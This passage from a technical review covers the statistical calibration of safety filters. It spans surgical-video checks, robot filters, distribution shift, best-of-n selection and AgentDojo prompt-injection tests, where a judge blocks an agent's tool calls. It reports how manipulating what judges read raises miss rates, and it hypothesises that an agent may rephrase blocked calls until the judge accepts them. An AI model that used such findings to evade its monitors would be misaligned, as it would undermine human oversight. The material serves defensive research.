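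In the test, the certified threshold confirmed only 13 per cent of sufficient videos, mainly because the detector separates them poorly from disputed ones (AUC 0.69). Even the best threshold that missed at most 10 per cent of disputed videos would have confirmed only 24 per cent of sufficient ones, and the operator could find that threshold only in hindsight. The gap between 13 and 24 per cent comes from the margin for sampling error, the other limits and chance differences between the two sets of videos.

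A less demanding option is to protect each group only on average over calibration sets. In the test, this rule missed two disputed videos, the same number as the certified rule, and confirmed 11 sufficient videos in time instead of 6. But when the researchers repeated the calibration on resampled development data, it broke at least one limit in 32 per cent of the runs, compared with 1.6 per cent for the certified rule.

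Stricter calibration did not make confirmations more trustworthy. The certified threshold removed 72 per cent of both the correct and the wrong confirmations made at the standard threshold, so selective risk (the false-discovery rate, or share of confirmations that are wrong) stayed just below one half. Xiang and colleagues also tried to certify selective risk itself, but no threshold passed on the development videos at a limit of 30 per cent or lower. The certified rule made 38 confirmations on those videos, 8 of them wrong. A filter with a selective risk of 30 per cent would make 8 or fewer errors in 38 confirmations about 15 per cent of the time, which is more than the 10 per cent that δ allows.

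### What a vote of three experts establishes

All of these miss rates are measured against the panel's verdict, but a different panel might have reached the opposite verdict on disputed videos. Xiang and colleagues' model of the 20-expert pool implies that, for a detector about as accurate as theirs, a new panel would reject only 57 per cent of the disputed videos confirmed at the standard threshold. Up to four in ten of these "misses" would then count as correct decisions, though this estimate depends heavily on the model.

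The results also depend on how the experts' votes are combined. The official labels follow the majority vote on each of three anatomical criteria. If a video instead counts as sufficient only when at least two experts accept all three criteria, the test set has 46 disputed videos, and the standard threshold misses 12 of them (26 per cent). In a second dataset, a single lenient annotator accounts for 18 of the 20 disputed cases.

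The researchers argue that the panel is still the right standard, because a hospital would audit the software against expert opinion. That is reasonable, but the certificate then limits only the software's disagreement with a panel, and the link between disagreement and injuries remains unmeasured. Using a panel as the standard also makes individual votes worth keeping, because nobody can use majority verdicts alone to see that the errors concentrate on disputed cases or to certify an error limit for those cases.

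Xiang and colleagues call a 10 per cent limit lax for a check before clipping. Certifying a 1 per cent limit requires at least 230 disputed videos at δ = 10 per cent. Disputed videos made up 19 per cent of the development set, so the operator would need about 1,200 videos in total and 3,600 expert reviews.

The theory suggests that better detectors make the problem worse, but this is less certain in practice. Among 11 detectors on the development videos, the more accurate ones tended to miss more disputed cases, but the confidence interval for this correlation (−0.03 to 0.92) includes zero. In the locked test of two detectors, the less accurate one missed 12 of 39 disputed cases and the more accurate one missed 8.

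### Robots that refuse safe actions

Labels take almost no effort to obtain in a simulation, so differences between filters mostly reflect the detectors. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* simulates a ball that a planner pushes through a maze, with a block in a different place each time. The filter checks each proposed action, a series of five pushes, and brakes the ball if it rejects the action. An action is hazardous if the ball would touch a wall or the block during the pushes or the subsequent braking. The researchers took one hazardous action from each of 598 calibration episodes and set the threshold at the eleventh-lowest score, which gives a 2 per cent limit on the miss rate.

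Each detector works on a latent, a short list of numbers that a network produces by compressing the camera image and the ball's position and speed. The first detector uses the latent from the planner's own network, which was trained to predict what happens next. The second uses the same kind of network, trained to predict both what happens next and the safety labels. The third uses a separate network trained only on safety labels.

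The researchers grouped similar latents and actions into cells to measure how many safe actions a latent forces a filter to refuse. If a cell contains 40 safe actions and one hazardous one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all 41 to stop the hazard. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard, so it is the lowest false-block rate at which such a filter can catch every hazard in the data.

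| Latent | Overlap | Miss rate, all hazards | Miss rate, hazards caused by the block | False-block rate | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% |
| Planner's, trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate safety network | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% |

The calibrated filters refused far fewer safe actions than the overlap would suggest, because they may miss 2 per cent of hazards and can make different decisions within a cell. Overlap also depends on cell size. Doubling the number of cells for the latent reduces overlap to 37 per cent for the separate network and about 85 per cent for the planner's latent. Overlap is useful for comparing latents at the same cell size, but it does not predict a false-block rate. Even the ranking is rough, because the second latent has slightly less overlap than the first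 but its filter refuses slightly more safe actions.

The filter on the planner's latent met the 2 per cent limit overall but, as in the surgical videos, did badly on one group of hazards, missing 15.3 per cent of those caused by the block. The researchers tested it on 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. The camera had recorded the block, but the planner's latent had not kept that information. The filter with the separate network told the two scenes apart in 86 per cent of pairs.

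The choice of latent matters more when the limit is strict. At a 0.2 per cent limit, the filter with the separate network refused 28 per cent of safe actions, while the other two refused about 65 per cent. At a 20 per cent limit, all three refused about 4 per cent. Part of the difference may come from how well each classifier learned its task. At the 2 per cent limit, a reference classifier given the exact positions of the ball and the block, which is all the relevant information, still refused 26 per cent of safe actions, more than the filter with the separate network did.

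The last column of the table shows how the refusals affect performance when the planner is in control. Without a filter, the planner reached 72 per cent of reachable goals, but 48 per cent of all episodes ended in a collision. With the separate-network filter, it reached as many goals and collisions fell to 7 per cent. The other two filters reduced collisions further, to 4 and 1 per cent, partly because they often stopped the ball before it got far. The 2 per cent guarantee does not cover any of these runs, because the calibration hazards came from random actions and a planner heading for a goal proposes different actions.

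## Tests where deployment differs from calibration

The proofs assume that deployed cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. Most held-out tests meet this condition because researchers split one dataset at random. In practice, an operator may move a filter to a new task or use the detector to select which cases reach the filter. The filter may also receive kinds of cases that the calibration set lacked, and an agent may behave differently once the filter starts blocking its actions.

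### Moving a threshold to a new task

Balaji took filters calibrated on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and applied them unchanged to the same models' answers on benchmarks of science questions, common-sense questions, yes-or-no questions that need several facts, and logic puzzles. The limit on selective risk stayed at each model's error rate on GSM8K. There were 72 combinations of model, benchmark and detector score, each counted separately.

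| Model's error rate on the new task | Combinations | Limit exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | 45 | 40 |
| Below the limit | 27 | 0 |

The excess was as large as 28 percentage points. The 27 combinations in the second row don't show that the filters worked, because a filter that allows everything would also have met the limit there. Such a filter would have exceeded the limit in only 45 combinations, and the tested filter met the limit in 5 of those.

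In the median combination, the error rate among allowed answers was 94 per cent of the error rate among all answers to the new task. On GSM8K, the median was about 76 per cent of the limit. The larger share of wrong answers on the new task explains only part of this difference. For example, if a filter lowers the error rate from 16 to 12 per cent on the old task, and the model gets 40 per cent of the new task wrong, a detector that separated right from wrong answers as well as before would give an error rate of 32 per cent among allowed answers, or 81 per cent of the new error rate. The observed 94 per cent suggests that the detectors also became worse at telling the answers apart. Balaji's finding that the filters helped less where the score's AUC on the new task was lower is consistent with this.

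An operator could have predicted the outcome in 67 of the 72 combinations just by comparing the model's error rate on the new task with the limit. About 100 labelled answers are enough to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points. However, Balaji decided to split the results by difficulty only after collecting the data. The combinations also share a few models, so they are not 72 independent tests.

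Cui and colleagues used RefCOCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, to calibrate their detector for boxes drawn around the wrong object. They set the threshold for an 8 per cent limit, then applied it to Objects365, a different image collection. The guarantee failed for two of the three models they tested there.

Object size is a likely reason. The detector compares the written box with a rough box that is typically off by about a tenth of the image's side, so the comparison is of little use for narrow objects. At most 1.5 per cent of written boxes were narrower than twice the typical error on RefCOCO and related datasets, compared with 60 to 67 per cent on Objects365. Cui and colleagues suggest that the comparison is unlikely to help if more than half of the boxes are this narrow, which an operator can check without labels. They found this rule after seeing the results, and an operator can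 use it only as a warning that the score has weakened. Setting a new threshold still requires labels from the new images.

### Groups missing from the calibration set

A filter can also fail on a familiar task when the cases come from new groups. Zhou and Wang measured this by splitting the same data in two ways. A random split put every group in both the calibration and test sets, while a grouped split used some groups for calibration and the others for testing. In their simulation, the grouped split used three of six groups for calibration. The share of unsafe cases ranged from 5 to 45 per cent across groups, and the detector worked better on some groups than on others.

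The next table shows how often the selective risk in the test exceeded the limit in 100 trials with δ = 10 per cent. The last column gives the results for a possible remedy, which sets a threshold for each calibration group and uses the lowest.

| Bound | Limit | Random split | Unseen groups | Unseen groups, lowest group threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 5% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 10% | 0% | 27% | 1% |
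| Clopper–Pearson | 20% | 1% | 30% | 7% |
| Betting | 10% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Betting | 20% | 1% | 29% | 3% |

The certified rules, including the betting bound at a 5 per cent limit, exceeded their limits on unseen groups in 9 to 30 per cent of trials. The cause is the change of groups and not a faulty bound, since the same rules almost never exceeded their limits on random splits of the same data. The failures could not be detected from coverage, which barely changed. At a 10 per cent limit, the Clopper–Pearson filter allowed 64 per cent of cases on the random splits and 62 per cent on unseen groups.

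Results on real data were mixed. Zhou and Wang used a detector of AI-generated images, where an unsafe case was a fake classified as a real photograph. They calibrated on fakes from four image generators and tested on fakes from three others. The Clopper–Pearson filter exceeded a 10 per cent limit in 2 per cent of trials and a 20 per cent limit in 6 per cent, both within the permitted δ. With an acoustic detector used on unseen types of machine, the filter exceeded a 40 per cent limit in 18 to 26 per cent of trials for three of the four scores.

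The low figures for image generators are averages over random choices of which generators to leave out. When the test set included all three generators whose fakes were hardest to detect, the filter exceeded the 20 per cent limit every time. With two of the three it did so in 21 per cent of trials, and with one or none it never did. The average stays low because only one of the 35 ways to choose three generators from seven includes all three of the hardest, but an operator faces whichever generators people use. The acoustic failures were also concentrated. For one score, the filter exceeded its limit in 63 per cent of the trials that tested it on valves, where the score's AUC was 0.545, and in no other trials.

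Using the lowest group threshold brought the overruns in the simulation back below 10 per cent but removed most of the coverage. With Clopper–Pearson, coverage on unseen groups fell from 62 to 2 per cent at a 10 per cent limit and from 90 to 28 per cent at a 20 per cent limit. For the image detector, it fell from 70 to 3 per cent at a 40 per cent limit.

The threshold for every case now depends on the hardest group, and each group needs its own evidence. Zhou and Wang had 200 calibration cases per group and corrected for 200 possible thresholds in each of three groups. At a 10 per cent limit, every group therefore needed at least 83 allowed cases, even if none were unsafe. Fixing one threshold per group in advance would reduce that minimum to 33, so some of the lost coverage is due to the search over thresholds and could be recovered.

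The remedy requires a group label for each calibration case, enough cases in each group, and some reason to believe that a new group will be no harder than the hardest calibration group. Zhou and Wang note that the remedy has no formal guarantee for unseen groups. If the old and new groups were exchangeable, a new group would be equally likely to have any difficulty rank. With three calibration groups, it would have a one in four chance of being the hardest. Even without sampling error, the operator would need nine calibration groups to reduce that chance to one in ten.

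### Letting the detector choose the answer

Many systems use a detector's score twice, first to pick the lowest-scoring of several answers that a language model writes to a problem, and then to filter the chosen answer. Picking by score sends the filter more of the wrong answers that the detector scores as low as right ones.

For example, suppose a model always fails on 20 per cent of problems and always succeeds on the rest. Each wrong answer has a 5 per cent chance of scoring below the threshold, and each right answer has a 50 per cent chance. With one answer per problem, the filter allows 41 per cent of answers, and 2.4 per cent of those are wrong. Now suppose the model generates 32 answers per problem and submits the one with the lowest score. If the scores are independent, at least one wrong answer scores below the threshold on 81 per cent of the problems the model cannot solve. The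 filter then allows 96 per cent of the submitted answers, and 17 per cent of those are wrong.

Balaji tested this with two models on GSM8K problems that the detectors had not seen. He calibrated each threshold on ordinary answers to half of the problems and applied it to selected answers to the other half. The limits were 10 per cent for Qwen3-4B and 16 per cent for Qwen3.5-4B.

| Model and score | Draws with a certificate | Error rate among allowed answers ÷ limit, one answer | Same ratio, best of 32 |
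|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 5% | 0.87 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-4B, token probabilities | 9% | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, token probabilities | 3% | 0.92 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 14% | 0.70 | 0.69 |

In the first row, about 15 per cent of allowed answers were wrong, although the limit was 10 per cent. Yet the test error exceeded the limit in at most 5.6 per cent of all calibration draws, well within the δ of 10 per cent. Anyone who checked only this failure rate would conclude that the guarantee still held.

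Block-all hides the failures, as it did in Balaji's simulations. In the first three rows, the procedure issued a certificate in 3 to 9 per cent of draws, too few to push the overall failure rate above 10 per cent. The operator can see the problem only in the error rate among allowed answers in the draws that produced a certificate.

Selection can also make the answers less accurate. With the probe on Qwen3-4B, accuracy peaked when the system chose between two answers and fell by 3.3 percentage points when it chose among more. With the probe on Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy kept rising, gaining 7.7 points in total. The samples were small, and Balaji does not claim to establish which scores are safe to use for selection.

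The operator can restore exchangeability by applying the same selection to the calibration problems. This requires generating 32 answers to each problem but grading only the chosen one. The larger drawback is lower coverage, which fell to 0.5 per cent or less at 32 answers for three of the four combinations in the table. Coverage rose from 9 to 22 per cent for the probe on Qwen3.5-4B. Selection had reduced that model's error rate to 12 per cent, so even a filter that allowed everything would have met the 16 per cent limit. The new certificate applies to only one selection rule, so an operator who later picks from 64 answers has to calibrate again.

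### When blocking changes what an agent does

Ray tested filters on a running agent, using the AgentDojo suite. The agent, a 7-billion-parameter model, worked on tasks while exposed to text planted to make it pursue an attacker's goal. A judge scored each tool call before it ran. Ray ran 949 episodes with no filter and 949 with each of two filters. He set the thresholds by hand, so the runs measure the drawbacks of blocking and do not test a certificate.

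The stricter filter used a 3-billion-parameter judge with a threshold of 0.5. The next table compares it with no filter.

| Type of task | Episodes | Successful attacks, without and with the filter | Calls blocked | Task success, without and with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 144 | 12, 0 | 91% | 38.2%, 37.5% |
| Slack (team chat) | 105 | 25, 3 | 60% | 21.9%, 16.2% |
| Travel | 140 | 8, 1 | 62% | 10.7%, 6.4% |
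| Workspace (office work) | 560 | 0, 0 | 85% | 26.4%, 16.3% |
| All | 949 | 45, 4 | 78% | 25.4%, 18.0% |

The filter stopped most attacks, but the agent completed 70 fewer tasks. Of those, 57 were workspace tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a filter. The lighter filter used a 7-billion-parameter judge with a threshold of 0.7 and blocked 12 per cent of calls. With it, attacks fell from 45 to 30, a drop that was not statistically significant across the task types, and task success was 24.3 per cent.

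The share of blocked calls was a poor guide to lost tasks. In banking, the filter blocked 91 per cent of calls, but the agent completed 54 tasks instead of 55. If each call had an independent 9 per cent chance of getting through, a task that needed two calls would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. The agent may have repeated blocked calls in a form the judge accepted, or many of the blocked calls may not have mattered to the task, but Ray's results do not show which.

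A judge that ranked AgentDojo's isolated instructions well in advance did not necessarily make a good filter for a live agent either. On banking instructions, Gemma-2-9B had an AUC of 0.92 and the 3-billion-parameter judge 0.73. In the live banking runs, the strictest Gemma filter blocked 35 per cent of calls but reduced attacks only from 12 to 9, and it lowered task success from 41 to 33 per cent. The thresholds were not matched, so these results do not establish that Gemma is the worse judge.

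Ray also reran 389 episodes in matched pairs. In 34 pairs, an attack succeeded only without the stricter filter, and in 5 only with it. For the lighter filter, the counts were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a filter as proof that blocking diverted the agent into them. That is plausible, but some could be chance variation, because identical settings did not always give identical runs. Without a filter, attacks on these types of task succeeded 45 times in the first experiment and 38 times in the rerun. A second unfiltered rerun would show how many new attacks to expect by chance.

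Ray's argument about two systems that differ only after a block does not depend on these counts. An example shows how much what must be given up for safety can differ between them. In both systems, an agent proposes two actions, the detector gives every action the same score, and the first action has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe. In system A, the second action is always safe. In system B, the second action is always safe if the filter allows the first, but unsafe half the time if the filter blocks it.

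An operator who wants no unsafe action to get through must block the first action in both systems, because the score does not separate safe actions from unsafe ones. In system A, the filter can then allow the second action, so it blocks 0.9 safe actions per episode on average. In system B, it must block the second action too, which raises the average to 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. The ROC curve and the unfiltered logs are the same for both systems, so the operator cannot use them to determine which average applies.

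If the operator knows how the agent reacts to a block, a filter that remembers earlier scores can use that knowledge to block fewer safe proposals. Ray works out an example in which an agent makes a second proposal after a block. The second proposal always gets the same score, but it is unsafe 60 per cent of the time if the first one scored high and 2 per cent of the time if it scored low. With a limit of 5 per cent on unsafe episodes, the best filter that remembers the first score blocks 0.55 safe proposals per episode. One that uses only the current score and the step number blocks 0.86, and one that applies the same threshold rule at both steps blocks 1.14. A better judge or more labels alone would not bring these two filters down to 0.55, because they lack information about what happened earlier in the episode.

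### Reweighting the calibration cases

If deployment changes gradually, recent calibration cases are more relevant than old ones. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, give each calibration case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and choose the highest threshold t at which

(w₁L₁(t) + … + wₙLₙ(t) + B) ÷ (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1) ≤ α.

With all weights equal to 1, this is ordinary conformal risk control. For losses between 0 and B, the expected loss on the next case is at most

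α + B × (v₁d₁ + … + vₙdₙ),

where vᵢ is wᵢ divided by the sum of all weights plus 1. The distance dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of all the cases changes when calibration case i and the new case swap places. It is a total variation distance, the measure that Hasan estimated for new toxin families. Under exchangeability every dᵢ is zero, and the limit is α again.

If the weights are all close to 1, dissimilar cases count almost fully and the extra term can be large, but if they are all close to zero, the rule returns block-all whatever the data. For steady drift, Farinhas and colleagues recommend weights that shrink by a constant factor with age, and they use 0.99 per step in one experiment. These weights never add up to more than 99, however long the record, so the rule cannot certify a limit below 1 per cent. At a 5 per cent limit, it allows misses with a total weight of 4,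 while 1,000 equally weighted cases would allow 49 misses.

The method is most useful for small changes. Suppose an operator has 150 old unsafe cases and 49 recent ones that match deployment, all independent. Then dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the old and new cases. If that distance is 0.01, weighting all the cases equally adds at most 1.5 percentage points to the limit on the miss rate. If it is 0.3, equal weighting could add 45 points, and the operator would do better to discard the old cases, because the 49 recent ones alone are enough to certify a miss rate of 2 per cent.

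The operator rarely knows the distances, as Farinhas and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest estimating or bounding them from assumptions about the drift. Unlabelled traffic alone is not enough to estimate the distances, because they also depend on how the labels have changed. The theorem also requires a monotone loss, so it does not cover selective risk, which Balaji and Zhou and Wang certified.

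### Calibrating to a stricter level

An operator can also allow for a change by calibrating to a lower level than the one they need. For joint risk, calibrating to α/2 is enough if the operator knows that the prevalence will at most double and that unsafe cases will otherwise look the same.

Ray proves a similar result for cases where someone tampers with what the judge reads. If tampering can raise the miss rate per action by at most η at any threshold, the operator calibrates to α/H − η, where H is the maximum number of actions in an episode. For a single action with α = 5 per cent and η = 3 percentage points, the operator calibrates to 2 per cent. Conformal risk control then needs at least 49 labelled unsafe cases instead of 19. In the equal-spread model with an AUC of 0.80, the false-block rate rises from 68 to 81 per cent. With five actions per episode, α/H is only 1 per cent, so if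 η is 1 percentage point or more, the operator has to block every action.

The operator needs an upper bound on η that holds at every threshold. Experiments cannot establish one, because someone may later find a more effective change than any the researchers tried. In Ray's tests, altering what the judges read raised the miss rate of 8 out of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points at a fixed threshold. No useful limit on the miss rate could allow for increases that large, so the operator would first have to make the judge or the system around it harder to manipulate.

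### Collecting fresh labels

Labelling new examples from deployment requires the least knowledge about what has changed. Cui and colleagues conclude that a guaranteed threshold needs labelled examples from the domain where the operator will use it. The minimum number of examples is the same as for any first certificate. The operator must collect them under the conditions of use, including the same rule for selecting answers, and the certificate is valid only until those conditions change.

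An operator can also use fresh labels to check whether an old certificate still holds. Suppose the limit on selective risk is 10 per cent and the operator regularly labels 200 randomly chosen allowed cases, raising an alarm if 28 or more are unsafe. If the risk is at its limit, fewer than 5 per cent of checks give a false alarm. If the risk has risen to 15 per cent, about 70 per cent of checks raise the alarm. Monitoring the miss rate takes more work, because the operator must also label blocked cases to find out how many unsafe cases there were in total.

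For an agent that reacts to blocking, the labels have to come from runs with the filter on. The simplest approach is to fix a threshold, run the agent and count the episodes that end in harm. These runs include the agent's reactions, so the operator does not need to model them. Ray's stricter filter let 4 attacks succeed in 949 episodes. If those were independent draws from deployment, the exact binomial upper bound on the rate of successful attacks would be about 0.8 per cent at δ = 10 per cent. But the same tasks and attack goals recur across episodes, so the data contain less information than 949 independent episodes would. Each new threshold would also need its own set of runs.
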